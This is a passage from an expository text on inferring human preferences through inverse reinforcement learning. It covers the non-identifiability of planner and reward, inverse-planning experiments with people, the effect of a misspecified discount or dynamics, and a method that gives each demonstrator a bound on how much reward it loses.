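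Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An agent that acts on the wrong reward could do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Take a traveller who always goes via B and walks. Three odd pairs explain this perfectly:

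- a traveller who wants nothing and follows this route regardless
- a short-sighted traveller who likes each of these steps for its own sake
- a traveller who dislikes each of these steps and always picks the worst next step

All three odd pairs are about as simple as a correct pair can be. Running a correct pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no correct pair can be much shorter than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs, so none of them is much longer than the policy.

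A similar argument applies to the true pair of planner and reward. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the policy stays the same and the program is almost no longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues their goals from one who has the opposite goals and always works against them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the odd pairs. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and centuries of work have not produced an agreed method for deciding. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. It needs only a programming language in which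 basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" responds to its own negative result by noting that people do infer each other's preferences, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions and urges researchers to find a minimal set. One approach it mentions starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational.

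Experiments that change the environment also rely on such an assumption. A traveller who plans might respond to a notice about B, but so might a short-sighted traveller whose liking for the road to B fell on reading the notice. Ruling out the second explanation requires assuming that news about one place doesn't change the traveller's taste for a step taken elsewhere. Eye movements and response times give evidence beyond the policy about how a person reaches a decision, but they too do not determine the sign of the reward.

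### What people assume about each other

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) measured some of these shared assumptions. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien, paused the film at various points and asked how likely each goal was. Sixteen people judged 99 clips. In a second experiment, another 16 saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point.

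The researchers compared these judgements with four models. Each model assumes that the alien usually takes an efficient path to its goal, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's judgements on data not used to fit the models.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
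| One goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that occasionally changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A goal that can change at every step | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model in effect uses only the latest move, and it usually works almost as well. It does worse when the latest move is ambiguous. If the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it and was now heading towards both A and B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B would have used the gap. The model gave the two about equal probability.

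People assume that others plan, and they explain a detour by a change of goal more readily than by bad planning. These assumptions can vary, however. In the second experiment, the best model had a noisier alien that changed its goal more often, perhaps because participants were told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. The experiments show how people interpret behaviour, but they can't show whether people interpret it correctly, because the aliens were dots with no goals of their own.

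### Small errors in the planning model

An observer who settles on a planning model will still get some details wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large the resulting error in the reward can be for the three most common models: perfect planning, softmax choice with ordinary Bellman values, and maximum causal entropy. For the last two, a wrong noise scale is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. But if the discount or dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5 on a STARC scale from 0 to 1, a level at which the true and inferred rewards have almost nothing in common.

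Assuming the wrong discount causes large errors when future values are large. Suppose either way home from B earns an extra reward of 100, and the road to B is 100 worse than before. The traveller still goes via B 79% of the time. An observer who knows all the other rewards but assumes a discount of 0.99 instead of 1 will undervalue the future at B by about 1, and so infer a reward for the road to B that is about 1 too high. An engineer who plans with that reward and the correct discount gets 91% going via B. If the extra amounts are 1,000, the error is 10 and practically everyone goes via B. With the original rewards, the error is only 0.003. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it includes far worse cases.

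An incorrect model of the dynamics causes similar errors when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose a ferry passenger gets a reward of 100 at a good harbour and −100 at a bad one. An observer who thinks the two harbours are equally likely can't distinguish this passenger from one who cares about neither, because both would have an expected reward of zero. If the ferry actually reaches the good harbour 51% of the time, the first passenger's expected reward is 2.

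*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that under either mistake the inferred reward may not even have the right optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the results hold for most models of behaviour, and shows that, when the dynamics are wrong, they hold for any policy calculated from the optimal action values.

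Errors in the observed behaviour are also a problem. Suppose one traveller prefers going via B and goes that way 50.2% of the time, while another prefers the direct road and goes via B 49.8% of the time. If they are otherwise indifferent, their rewards are opposites, and the STARC distance between them is the maximum, 1. Yet it would take a very long record to tell the travellers apart. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. Confusing the two travellers matters little if their choices are nearly even because they hardly care which way they go, but it matters a lot if they care a great deal and choose erratically.

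Skalse and Abate conclude that their results are a serious challenge for anyone who wants to learn people's preferences from behaviour. The results rule out guarantees that hold for all possible rewards, but they do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the worst cases, provided that the true reward is still among them. Limiting the size of values would help in the example with the discount.

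### Demonstrators with known limits

The observer can assume only a limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without modelling the mistakes themselves. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator such a limit, ε. They keep a candidate reward if, under that reward, every demonstrator's total is within ε of the best possible total, so adding a demonstrator can only remove candidates.

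A limit of this kind is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. A tight enough limit rules out a person who works against their own goals, since they would lose far more than ε, but it still allows a constant reward, under which nobody loses anything. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the remaining rewards, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform some poor policy, such as acting at random.

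They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moved the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers then scored the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score, so zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

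Maximum entropy inference does badly here because it treats common behaviour as good behaviour. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so ignoring it looks like a preference. Under the other method, a demonstrator who ignores a portal shows only that ignoring it is at most ε worse than using it, so the one who uses it may still be right.

A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made errors with the other four. The model trained with Kim and colleagues' method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. Scoring all answers equally would have given 50%.

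If the observer doesn't know the true limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward, but the demonstrator adds no information if they are too loose.
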